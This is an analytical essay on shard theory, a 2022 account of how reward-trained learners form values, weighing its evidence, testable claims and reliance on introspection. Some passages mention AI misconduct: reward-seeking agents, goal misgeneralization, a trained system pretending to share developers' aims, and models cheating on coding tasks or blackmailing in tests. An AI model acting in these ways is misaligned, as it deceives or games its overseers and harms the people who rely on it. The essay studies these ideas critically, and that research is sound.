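# Shard theory: how good its evidence is and whether its predictions can be tested

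## What shard theory says about how values form

Shard theory is an account of where the values of people and trained AI systems come from. Its central claim is that a learner shaped by rewards develops many separate influences on its decisions, rather than a single overall goal, and that these influences together are its values. The theory calls each influence a shard, meaning a learned computation that affects decisions in situations like those in which reward strengthened it and is idle in others.

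Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in 2022, in web essays rather than journal articles. Pope was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects the essays as a series on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The series dates from 14 July 2022 and also credits Charles Foster and Logan Smith. Its main essay, on human values, came out on 4 September.

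### The vocabulary of reinforcement

Most of the theory's terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from trial and feedback. The feedback is a number called the reward, which a learning process uses to strengthen or weaken the computations behind an action. Programmers write the rule that issues reward to an AI system. In people, according to the theory, reward comes from simple inborn circuits, such as one that responds to sugar. Each time reward changes the learner is called a reinforcement event.

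A policy is the learned mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) quotes the standard textbook's description of reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner accepts that the agent learns a mapping from situations to actions, but he denies that the trained agent will usually aim for the reward.

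An agent does and thinks many things before a reward arrives, and credit assignment determines which of them the reward strengthens. In Turner's example, a person goes out for pizza with friends, and the first bite triggers reward. Before that bite, the person thought that the friends would be fun to see, that the pizza shop was close, and that the slice was near enough to bite. Credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions responsible for the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations.

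For an artificial neural network the process has an exact form. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the kind Turner has in mind, changes the network's adjustable numbers $\theta$ after an action $a$ in a situation $s$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to that action in that situation, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that sets how fast the network learns. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action more probable. A positive reward moves $\theta$ in that direction, a negative reward moves it in the opposite direction, and a larger reward moves it further. The reward enters only as a multiplier on the change, which is why Turner and Pope compare it to a chisel. Turner's first version of the essay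 said, more loosely, that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it does not hold in general for such algorithms, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

A world model is an agent's learned representation of how things are and what follows from what. For example, a person's world model might include that there is milk in the refrigerator and that opening the door will reveal it.

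### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner's example is a baby who comes to like juice. At first the baby has reflexes and some aimless movement, and doesn't know what juice is. It grabs a pouch that happens to be within reach, and some of the juice gets into its mouth. An inborn circuit detects the sugar and issues reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which at this age are little more than "pouch in view, so reach". The next time something like a pouch appears, the baby is a little more likely to reach for it.

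After many such events the baby has a cluster of computations, called the juice shard, that all push towards drinking juice. The shard is active when a pouch is in sight or when the surroundings are like those where the baby drank juice before. It has little or no effect at bath time.

The baby is also learning to predict what it will see, hear and feel, and so it builds a world model in which pouches still exist when it looks away. Reward can now strengthen computations that use this model, such as turning around to fetch a pouch left behind. According to the theory, the shard from then on concerns juice as the world model represents it, rather than the taste signal that triggered the reward or the reward itself. It therefore favors plans that end with the baby drinking juice, whereas a shard tied to the taste signal would also favor plans that produced the signal without any juice.

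The claim is about most shards, and Turner allows in a footnote that some can attach to sensations. If people had to choose between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without pizza, he thinks most would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry.

Once the baby can plan, the shard influences which plans the baby considers and carries out. Proponents describe shards as "bidding" for plans, a metaphor that can make the process sound cleverer than it is. Suppose that remembering the taste of juice has led the baby to plans that ended in a drink. Reward will have strengthened that act of remembering, so the memory will now tend to surface when juice is available. Reward can't have strengthened a mental move the baby has never tried, so there is no reason to expect the shard to produce it. The baby will have other shards too, perhaps one for playing with adults. With a juice pouch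 on one side and an interesting adult on the other, the baby may go back and forth between them, as the balance of active shards shifts with what it is looking at.

The same steps are supposed to produce social values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the main essay, gives the example of a person whose reward circuitry responds to a friend's smile. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke, and this forms a "friendship shard".

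Shard theory has two further ways to explain how moral principles could develop from rewards as simple as juice. The first is the learned reinforcer. A dog that always hears a certain sound before a treat eventually finds the sound itself rewarding. In the same way, reward can spread from sugar and smiles to things for which no inborn circuit exists. The second, which Pope described to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023), is that a state of mind can activate a shard. A person might have a shard that becomes active when their own thinking turns rude and pushes the next thought towards politeness, without any outward sign.

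Pope uses "value" broadly, to cover both which plans come to mind and how people rank them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think first of firefighters carrying her to safety. They do not think of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. On Pope's view, values influence which options people consider before they start comparing them. He declined to say whether one shard both suggests and ranks plans or different shards specialize, because he saw no evidence for preferring either description.

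### Three assumptions about people, and the step to AI

The human version of the theory first assumes that most of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles most learning and deliberate thought, starts out roughly random. Pope qualified this on AXRP, saying that genes lay out the structure of the cortical regions but that this layout holds little information about behavior. He also granted that some behavior is inborn, such as the heartbeat, the tendency of the eyes to follow faces, and probably the flinch from pain. An understanding of language is not present at birth.

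The next assumption is that the brain learns by predicting its inputs. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, the brain can check a prediction about the next second one second later. Pope thinks the brain predicts input from all the senses at once and over many timescales, from what the eyes will see next to whether an illness is coming on.

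Shard theory assumes that the brain does reinforcement learning, that simple inborn circuits are the original source of reward, and that the brain learns additional reinforcers over a lifetime.

Shard theory does not imply that people are blank slates, and Pope rejects that reading. His starting guess for any behavioral trait is that genes and environment matter about equally. He thinks genes build a reward circuit that responds more or less strongly to sugar, and a person then learns to want ice cream by eating it in childhood. In his view, genes do not directly build the circuitry that makes a person see ice cream and want it.

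Pope and Turner apply the same account to AI systems. Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes a research program on how reinforcement schedules relate to the values that people and machines acquire. Pope's favorite comparison is with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train such a model to predict text, much as the brain learns to predict its sensory input. They then use reinforcement learning to direct what the model has learned, a stage that Pope described in 2023 as a small addition to the first. On this view, the trained network contains shards of its own. *Shard Theory*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, goes further and suggests that shards in a large network could be intelligent enough to negotiate with one another.

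In 2022, it was still uncertain how well shard theory applied to language models. Turner wrote in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model already trained on text starts reinforcement learning with different computations in place, and that he had not yet tried to analyze what difference this makes.

### Why its authors study people

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Researchers in the field have no successful AI system to copy. In the essay that opens their series, Pope and colleagues use people as their example instead. They argue that human development is the only process anyone has observed that reliably produces intelligent agents who care about things in the world, and that it is therefore worth understanding in detail. People care about their children and their dogs, for example, and not only about the sensations that children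 and dogs cause.

Pope also has a stronger reason, which he explains by comparing two ways to copy a painting. A photograph will match the original's colors better than a hand-painted copy. But if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turns out to matter, the hand-painted copy may have captured some of it, because the copyist repeated the process that produced the original, while the photograph will have captured none. Pope thinks that nobody can list everything that matters about human values either, so it is safer to repeat the process that produced them.

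This does not commit him to raising AI systems like children, because he thinks the usual training of language models already resembles human learning closely enough and that some features of the brain would be bad to copy. For example, a person can reason their way to a new moral philosophy without any outward sign, and he does not want a machine to be able to do that. He also does not think the theory guarantees good values, since some people are evil and a theory that ruled this out would be false of people. He concludes only that prediction plus reinforcement is the kind of process that can produce real values, so alignment researchers who work with it are not doomed from the start.

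### Two rival pictures

Pope and Turner most want to replace the fixed-goal model, in which an agent maximizes one objective that stays the same across situations. Economists and decision theorists usually write this objective as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and model the agent as choosing whatever gives the highest expected number. Pope's counterexample is a person who hides the Oreos. He argues that if eating Oreos had one fixed utility and fitness another, the person would weigh the two and act on the answer, and hiding the packet would achieve nothing. Under shard theory, one would expect the person to hide them. The shards active while the person is calmly planning the week favor fitness, and because seeing an Oreo would activate a different shard, the person plans to keep the Oreos out of sight.

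Pope no longer believes that shards would learn to bargain with each other until the whole agent behaved as if it had one utility function, as a defender of the fixed-goal model could argue. The bargaining seems to require far too much computation. To weigh the shards correctly, the agent would have to predict every situation it might later face, and the number of possible situations probably grows exponentially.

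The other rival theory divides the mind into subagents, each a small rational agent with its own utility function, and explains behavior by how they resolve their conflicts. Shard theory is easy to confuse with this because it also has many conflicting parts, but a shard need not be rational, or an agent at all. It can be a reflex that is rarely active. By default it does no planning and only carries out strategies that reward has strengthened. A shard must also come from past reinforcement, while a subagent's desires may be inborn. Proponents allow, however, that some shards become sophisticated enough to pursue a goal strategically, and these are hard to tell from subagents.

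### Three objections

The theory is open to three objections. Examples such as the pizza and the Oreos rely on readers recognizing their own thinking, and Pope himself warned on AXRP, when discussing a different idea, against taking introspection literally. The analogy between the brain and trained neural networks may be too loose for conclusions about one to apply to the other. The theory also makes few predictions that could turn out false, and this problem is worse because it has neither an exact definition of a shard nor a procedure for finding one.

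## How to break the theory into claims that could be shown false

Shard theory consists of several claims. Nearly every researcher in the field already accepts some of them, so confirming those would change few minds, but others would surprise most people if true. When judging a claim, it helps to ask how much more likely an observation is if that claim is true than if a rival account is.

### How much one observation can count

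The Bayes factor puts a number on this. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and multiplying it by the earlier odds between the two hypotheses gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(T \mid O)}{P(R \mid O)} = \frac{P(O \mid T)}{P(O \mid R)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(R)}.$$

Here $T$ is shard theory, $R$ is a rival and $O$ is the observation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone considers only shard theory and one rival hypothesis, and thinks them equally likely. They then see that a trained agent behaves differently in different situations. The probability of this observation is 0.95 if shard theory is true, but still 0.80 if the rival is true, because almost any capable agent adapts to its surroundings. The Bayes factor is about 1.19, so the probability of shard theory rises from 50% to 54%.

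Suppose that altering one small part of a network changes its behavior in only one kind of situation. This result has a probability of 0.70 under shard theory and 0.10 under the rival. Observing it multiplies the odds in favor of shard theory by 7, raising its probability from 50% to 87.5%. Moving the odds as far would take about a dozen independent observations that each have a probability of 0.95 under shard theory and 0.80 under the rival.

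If the prediction had failed and the agent had behaved the same way everywhere, the probability of shard theory would have fallen to 20%. But someone who starts at even odds would give that result only a one-in-eight chance, so the test carries little risk for the theory.

### Nine claims

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Pope and Turner's group, divided the theory into nine theses, warning that he had probably misrepresented the group in a few places. One thesis concerns goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended.

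Only the claims in the first column are Chan's, shortened here. The counter-observations and ratings come from applying the Bayes factor to his list.

| Chan's claim | What would count against it | What a rival expects | How much it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shards are a good model of agents. | One objective predicts an agent's choices in many new situations better than a set of context-dependent influences does. | Fixed-goal model: one ranking of outcomes covers every situation. | Little, without a definition of a shard |
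| 2. Shards mostly care about things in the agent's world model. | Agents that can have either a thing or the sensation it causes usually choose the sensation. | Reward-seeking: the agent prefers whatever produces the signal. | Some |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped. | Shards regularly use tactics that the agent has never tried. | Subagents: each part can plan, so it can invent tactics. | Little |
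| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent pursues. | When reward and the things that used to bring it come apart, agents follow the reward. | Reward-seeking: broad training favors agents that follow reward. | Much |
| 5. Shards that plan strategically take control. | Reflex-like shards keep their influence through long training. | Merging: the parts reconcile and none of them wins. | Some |
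| 6. Values depend heavily on the path of training and little on the network's architecture. | Reordering the training leaves values unchanged, or a new architecture changes them. | Built-in structure: architecture helps decide which values form. | Much |
| 7. Developers can reliably shape final values through the reward schedule. | Runs with the same schedule but different random starting points end in different values. | Most other alignment plans: developers also need further tools, such as ways to read a network's internals. | Much |
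| 8. Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment. | Developers who understand how values form still cannot prevent harmful ones. | Two problems: choosing a good objective, and getting the agent to pursue it. | Little |
| 9. The theory describes human values well. | People share a value that no reward in their lives could explain. | Inborn values: evolution built some of them directly. | Little for one person, more for a value that everyone shares |

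Claim 3 is weak because, as Chan noted, the theory doesn't specify what form the bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action, so almost any decision is compatible with it. Claim 8 is mostly advice about how to divide the work of alignment.

The rival theories are also closer to shard theory than they appear in the table, which leaves few observations that could favor one account over another. A writer who favors subagents told Chan that subagents can also be inactive most of the time, and that they compete through bids whose success depends partly on past reinforcement. Chan had also contrasted shard theory with Steven Byrnes's model of the brain, in which a small inborn system steers a large learning system. Byrnes replied that he more or less agrees that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions are inborn.

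Claim 5 has a mechanism that researchers could measure. Chan's toy version gives each shard $i$ a strength $z_i$, and the agent follows that shard with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a person has a health shard and a candy shard of equal strength, so each wins half the time. The health shard plans ahead and steers the person away from the candy store. The candy shard then rarely acts, so reward rarely strengthens it, and its $z$ stays the same while the health shard's $z$ grows. Once the gap reaches 3, the candy shard wins less than 5% of the time. But the theory doesn't say how fast this should happen, so a slow decline would look like no decline in a short experiment. Chan wasn't sure whether shards would take control from each other or merge.

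Claims 6 and 7 are easiest to test together. If both are true, values must depend on what developers control, such as the rewards and the order of experiences, and hardly at all on a network's random starting numbers. Chan had some evidence against this from tiny networks that learn to add numbers and keep the remainder, as on a clock face. They do this by combining wave frequencies, and four networks with the same data and settings but different random starts settled on different frequencies. Architecture also mattered. A small transformer, the design behind most language models, used three to five frequencies, while a simpler kind of network of comparable size used up to 50. These results are only a reason for caution, because the two claims are about what an agent pursues, not how it computes an answer.

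It isn't clear that the theory's proponents hold claim 6. In a note added to the transcript of his AXRP interview, Pope cites a study in which image classifiers with different architectures learned images in much the same order, and he concludes that deep learning doesn't depend much on order. That fits the half of the claim about architecture but is hard to reconcile with the half about path dependence. In the interview, he argued that blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people despite very different experience. Turner, however, has written that a person's shards depend sensitively on past reinforcement. They could both be right if some differences in experience matter and others don't, but unless the theory has a rule for telling which ones matter, it can accommodate similar values and different values equally well.

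### What counts as a shard

Chan's main complaint was that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one. He didn't know how he would identify a shard in a neural network, or in himself.

The usual definition leaves open how similar two situations must be for the same shard to be active in both, and where one computation ends and the next begins. A reader of the main essay asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether that number changes over time, and whether training can move a neuron from one shard to another. One supporter has described shards as dense regions in a continuous spread of possible inner agents, each with its own values. Shards of that sort have no sharp edges and are made of agents, whereas under the usual definition a shard need not be an agent. Two researchers could therefore study the same network, disagree about whether it has shards,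 and both be right by their own definitions.

Later, after studying a network that solves mazes, Turner listed claims that he considered distinctive of shard theory. He claimed that an agent has several goals and the context determines which are active, that past reinforcement allows a researcher to predict which goals a given situation will activate, and that each goal consists of smaller circuits that a researcher can alter separately. The list still isn't a definition, but it gives someone with access to a network specific things to look for, any of which could be absent.

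### A theory, or a language for stating one

Jacy Reese Anthis, a social scientist, was puzzled that anyone called shard theory a theory, and divided what people meant by the name into four parts. The hunch is that a human brain acts reasonably in line with its many values, so something similar might work for AI. The question is how the brain does this and how AI designers could use the answer. The theory is the part of the answer that explains the brain, which Pope and Turner were still working out. The insight is what designers should do as a result.

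This sorting is useful because a hunch can produce no useful results without being false, and an insight can fail in an AI system even if the account of the brain behind it is correct. Claim 9 in Chan's list belongs to the theory, while claims 7 and 8 are insights. Evidence about children's brains bears directly on claim 9 but only indirectly on whether a reward schedule will work for a machine.

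Anthis also suspected that "value" could replace "shard" in the main essay with very little loss of meaning. He thought Pope and Turner were mostly developing a language, and compared it to the notations that statisticians and computer scientists invented for cause and effect, which let people state causal theories clearly enough to test.

Turner agreed that "theory" may have been the wrong word and that it did not yet make precise predictions. He thought it did make informal ones, such as that an agent trained on mazes would learn several goals and switch between them by context. He also conceded that "shard theory" sometimes meant the account of people and sometimes the account of AI, and that listeners had to work out which. If evolution turned out to have built many human values directly, the account of people would be seriously undermined, but the account of AI could survive, because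 a network that starts from random numbers does not inherit values from evolution.

### Testing the theory through its assumptions

Another reader of the main essay asked whether the theory made any falsifiable predictions, perhaps about biases or moral decisions. Turner replied that it is "best falsified via its assumptions". If the brain did not do reinforcement learning, that would be enough to discount the essay's reasoning. If evolution had built the mind mostly from specialized modules, shards would probably not explain most of human values.

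Turner was less hopeful about experiments on the theory as a whole. A person's shards depend on a long history of rewards, and the effect of each reward depends on what the person believed at the time. Someone who receives a banana may learn different things depending on why they think they got it. So the theory does not rule out wide ranges of values or actions, and Turner thought it shouldn't, because people value very different things.

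His answer about assumptions is more useful for weakening the theory than for supporting it. Refuting an assumption removes an argument for the theory but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Evolution could have put context-dependent influences in the brain, and an AI system trained by reinforcement learning does reinforcement learning whatever the brain does. Confirming an assumption helps even less, because rival theories share it. Byrnes thinks that the brain does reinforcement learning, and so might someone who believes that people simply maximize pleasure. Suppose shard theory gave a 0.99 probability to finding that the brain does reinforcement learning, and a rival gave it 0.95 (invented numbers again). If the two theories started at even odds, that finding would raise the probability of shard theory from 50% to 51%.

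Turner's point about history is stronger. Geologists can't work out the shape of a valley without knowing the rock and the rainfall, and that isn't a flaw in geology. But they can predict what more rain would do, and shard theory should allow the same kind of prediction without an agent's whole history. An experimenter could randomly pick half of a group of agents and give them extra reward for some behavior in one setting. If shard theory is right, the behavior should become more common in similar settings and change little elsewhere. If the extra reward had changed a single fixed goal, the effect should also appear in settings unlike the original, wherever the new goal would affect behavior.

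The experiment is even easier with AI systems, because developers can record every reward and rerun the training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a person. The obstacle Turner described applies mostly to testing the human version of the theory.

### Do the shards add anything?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, wondered what shards contribute even if all the theory's assumptions are true. He compared the theory with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level. In his simplified description, one part of the program turns a position into an internal summary, a second uses the summary to choose a move, and a third, the value function, uses it to estimate how good the position is. The parts that choose moves learn by something close to prediction, while the value function learns from occasional rewards that the programmers fixed in advance.

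Roger wrote that this is very close to shard theory, except that shard theory replaces the value function with a collection of shards. He could not see what that replacement predicted beyond "the value function is a neural network", since neural networks often learn things that depend on context. He asked whether shards were a way of describing a network in human terms or a claim about which kind of network would form, given that some networks are not very shard-like.

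A little algebra shows how serious the problem is. Let $V(s)$ be the value that an agent gives to a situation $s$, let $a_i(s)$ be how active shard $i$ is there, and let $v_i(s)$ be how strongly that shard favors the situation. Then

$$V(s) = \sum_i a_i(s)\, v_i(s).$$

With no limit on the number of shards, this equation rules nothing out, because a separate shard for each situation, active only in that situation, can reproduce any value function. A single shard that is always active can also reproduce any value function, including that of an agent with one fixed goal.

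The equation rules nothing out until someone restricts what counts as a shard. The list Turner made after the maze work includes suitable restrictions, such as that a researcher can alter the network's parts separately and that its goals match its training history. A network could have a context-dependent value function and still fail either test. Roger's objection therefore holds against the bare statement that agents consist of shards, but not against a version that includes these restrictions.

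Another critic said that shard theory was neither a theory nor a hypothesis, but a restatement of what machine-learning researchers often assume by default, that a network is a set of heuristics. Turner replied that people who assume this usually picture many shallow statistical rules side by side, while he means heuristics that build on each other until they add up to intelligence. If so, the interesting part is how they build on each other, and the theory mostly leaves this out. It starts with rules such as "if a diamond is near, go to it" and ends with shards that plan and negotiate, and Turner has agreed that there is a substantial gap in between.

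### The predictions Pope has made

When Daniel Filan asked on AXRP for falsifiable predictions, Pope said these were hard to make about human values because people differ so much. He gave a fear of tall sunflowers as an example of something the theory can't explain. No inborn reward circuit relates to tall sunflowers, so the theory gives no reason for people in general to fear them, and people in general don't. The example shows that the theory can't explain every possible observation.

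The example shows that the theory rules something out, but not much. It rules out a fear that everyone shares and that no reward could have produced. If only one person were afraid of sunflowers, a childhood bee sting could explain it. Feelings that many people share can be awkward tests too. When a reader asked how romantic jealousy could grow out of simple rewards, a defender of the theory admitted not knowing, then suggested imitation or the bad experience of ending up alone. To explain why rats seek out salt the first time their bodies need it, Pope adds inborn circuitry that links the need to the rat's world model. Such additions may well be correct, but each one makes it harder to find a shared value that the theory can't explain.

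Pope described most of the theory's successes as retrodictions, meaning that it accounts for things people already knew. One is that the AI methods that work best resemble the way he thinks the brain learns, though he credited this to the broader idea that values come from simple reinforcement, not necessarily to shard theory itself. The other is how much the apparent values of language models vary with context.

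A retrodiction can be good evidence, because the Bayes factor doesn't depend on whether the result came before or after the theory. But someone who already knows the result may overestimate how strongly their theory implied it. The variation in language models' behavior across contexts is also weak evidence for another reason. These models learn to continue every kind of text, from recipes to threats, so almost any theory would predict that variation.

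Pope also predicted that nothing qualitatively better than self-supervised learning plus reinforcement learning will come along. He added that alternatives will usually either fail or turn out to be the same thing in disguise, so a defender of the prediction could claim that any successful alternative is really the same method.

His other prediction was that useful AI systems will not pursue roughly the same thing in every context. He said someone could perhaps build a system that does, but it would be useless, like a text model that turns every conversation into a discussion of a wedding party. Filan pointed out that such a model would need to be flexible, since each conversation requires a new route to the wedding. Pope answered that developers had actually produced such a model by training it too hard to write positive text. When it could find no route, it ended the document and started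 a new one about a wedding party.

That story supports Filan's side at least as well, because the model had one goal and more than one way of reaching it. An agent with a fixed goal will also behave differently in different situations, so we can't use varied behavior alone to tell the two accounts apart. Testing Pope's prediction requires a way to tell whether an agent's goals have changed or only its means of reaching them. It also requires a standard of usefulness set in advance, because otherwise any fixed-goal system that appears could be dismissed as useless.

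### Does a young program have to meet this standard?

Chan called shard theory an ongoing research program rather than a well-tested scientific theory, and he expected its proponents to revise many of its claims. He praised them for their ambition and for making substantive progress within months. If Anthis is right that the proponents were building a language, 2022 was too early to ask for numerical predictions, because people often have to work with a loose concept for a while before they can define it well.

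But the theory was also used to support conclusions. Pope said on AXRP that it made him much more optimistic about giving machines good values, and less worried that a trained system would pretend to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. A language for stating theories can't justify either attitude, because that takes claims that could have been false. To the extent that the theory was too young to make such claims, it gave no good reason for reassurance.

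The excuse also becomes less convincing over time. Turner later wrote that he got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material, and decided to pursue experimental results instead. Chan had also recommended experiments, including a search for shards in small agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### Are the rivals any easier to test?

Defenders of shard theory can fairly reply that other accounts of what AI systems will want are no better. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a theory of deep learning is functionally unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences rather than earlier systems. They direct this criticism at Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that present training methods will produce machines with alien preferences that end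 up killing everyone. Barnett and his co-authors have a stake in the dispute because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite cases from current systems, such as models that cheat on coding tasks or blackmail someone in a test, and say that these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is distinctly human. But people have always cheated, flattered and blackmailed, and a theory of "human drives" that covers all of it also rules out very little.

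Some readers of the essay objected that a logical argument is also a reason to believe something, and that the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are far more capable. Both objections are reasonable, but the argument still rests on premises about how training shapes a network, and researchers can test those premises on existing networks.

Pope has a similar complaint about the fixed-goal model. He said on AXRP that anything maximizes some utility function, even a brick, if the function rewards obeying the laws of physics. Researchers can also rewrite a neural network as an optimizer with an explicit objective and exactly the same outputs, but the objective reveals no more about the network's preferences than the network's raw numbers did. He is right, and the equation for shards has the same fault when nobody limits the number of shards.

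These comparisons show that it would be unfair to reject shard theory for being vague and then adopt an equally vague rival, but they don't make shard theory more probable. If two accounts each give an observation a probability of 0.8, the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Some rivals also aren't vague. One of them, the hypothesis that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward, predicts what an agent will do when reward no longer comes from its usual sources, and shard theory mostly predicts the opposite.

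## How much introspection and everyday human examples can prove

Pope and Turner argue for much of shard theory with everyday scenes, such as a baby reaching for juice, a night out with friends, or a person who loves a dog and avoids cocaine. These scenes are persuasive because readers recognize them. How much that recognition counts as evidence depends on the example's purpose.

### What the examples are for

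Some examples only have to show that something is possible. Turner uses drugs as an example of this kind, to argue that a learner trained on reward doesn't have to end up pursuing reward. Mathematicians have proved that certain learning algorithms eventually find the behavior that earns the most reward. One of these, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation. If cocaine on the far side of the world carries an enormous reward, the situations next to it gain value, then the situations next to those, until the high value reaches the learner's present location and it sets off to take the drug. Most people never do this. Turner's explanation is that the proofs need conditions that real learners don't meet. For example, the learner would have to try every action at least once, and a real learner that did so would soon die.

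He makes a similar argument from evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet people do not organize their lives around leaving as many as they can. The widespread use of contraception shows this without any need for introspection. So selecting for an outcome doesn't imply that whatever is selected will want that outcome.

Other examples, such as CHAI's story of the friend's smile, illustrate a mechanism. They make a claim easier to understand but not more likely to be true. The friend is invented, as are the thoughts that Turner lists before the first bite of pizza. Turner knew the risk of describing a learning process in plain English, and wrote that he was not certain his account was right but had only his own concepts to reason with.

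The same stories are harder to rely on when they also serve as evidence for the mechanism. People usually don't "wirehead", which means triggering their own reward directly and giving up everything else. Turner thinks this is because reinforcement has taught them to care about things such as dogs, and they can foresee that wireheading would make them stop caring. This may be right, but everyday experience shows only that people usually don't wirehead, and other explanations may fit that fact just as well.

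### When people look inside and disagree

The way the essays argue suggests that shard theory rests on introspection, but it is harder to find a critic who says so. Chan comes closest, speculating at the end of his objections that he disagreed with the theory's proponents partly because the theory didn't match his own internal experience well.

Other people have reported inner experiences that fit the rival theories. One commenter wrote that, if they could modify themselves, they would strengthen a handful of goals, such as having a positive impact or mastering a skill, and throw out the rest, such as the desires for good food and revenge. The goals they would keep felt more like maximizing something. Another asked about therapies in which people talk to different "parts" of themselves, because those parts seem to have their own pictures of the world, while the theory's proponents guess that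 all shards share one. Introspective reports can therefore be cited for the fixed-goal model and the subagent model as well as for shard theory.

If an argument for shard theory depends on readers recognizing their own thinking in it, a sincere reader who doesn't is evidence against the theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of readers would find the theory familiar if it were true and 50% would if it were false. Each reader who finds it familiar then multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.2, and each who doesn't multiplies them by 0.8, so one of each multiplies the odds by 0.96, which barely changes them. The readers who speak up also aren't a random sample, since people who find the theory familiar are probably more likely to work on it. If readers disagree because their minds differ, the examples describe only some people, while the theory is supposed to cover human values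 in general.

An exchange about food shows how quickly this kind of argument stalls, because the two sides can agree about everything people do and still disagree about why they do it. A reader told Turner that delicious food is a legal, socially accepted way of triggering reward, and that people pursue it everywhere. Turner replied that lots of people, including himself, don't care much about delicious food, and that few make it the center of their lives. The reader then suggested that even writing clever comments in that discussion might be a way to get a pleasant feeling of status, and asked how anyone could be sure it wasn't.

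### What people can report about their own choices

Psychologists have tested how well people can explain their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

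Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by applying a common-sense theory of what usually causes it, rather than by observing their own mental processes. In several of their studies, people who only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it. This is a problem for the friendship example, which readers may find convincing because it matches what people already believe about friendship. It would match those beliefs whether or not reward built the friendship shard.

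Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, questioned what the stocking study proves. People probably inspected the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the one before. Position could then have affected the choice only through those comparisons. A shopper who said the last pair seemed better made may have correctly reported the immediate reason for the choice, but missed that position had influenced the comparison.

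In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons for the choice, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

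Later work suggests that people can do better with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment but had an expert interviewer guide some participants through a detailed description of their choice. Those participants detected the swap 80% of the time. The interview may have given them better access to how they chose, but they could also have noticed the swap more often only because they remembered the face better.

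These experiments cast less doubt on people's reports of what they want than on their reports of why they want it. Participants in the photograph study could point to the face they preferred, and most of them went wrong only later, when they explained their choice. But people's reports of what they want are not fully reliable either. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a survey of moral opinions and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. When the participants reviewed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first marked.

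The psychologist Nick Chater holds a more extreme view, which Susan Blackmore summarizes in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*. He thinks that people make up their beliefs and desires on the spot, as a novelist invents a character's, and that what they call an emotion is a quick interpretation of their situation and ambiguous signals from the body. If he is right, even "I want to see my friend" is a guess. But a parent who looks after a child for twenty years has shown lasting concern through their actions, even if their descriptions of it are unreliable.

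Accurate reports of what people want are not enough to establish shard theory, because its main claim is about how those wants arose, often through reinforcement events years earlier. Nobody can check the juice example from memory, because it happens to a baby. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a review of the theory against psychology and neuroscience, adds that conditioning can make someone reach for a thing without consciously recognizing what they have learned. A person could therefore have the history that shard theory describes without knowing it.

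On AXRP, Pope dismissed the orthogonality thesis, the view that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, partly because he thought people had arrived at it by introspecting. Filan asked whether introspection shouldn't be a good method if brains really work like trained neural networks. Pope replied that networks are bad at describing themselves. He added that introspecting at one moment shows a person the product of learning, while the thesis is about what different kinds of training produce. Shard theory is also about what training produces, so the same limit applies to it.

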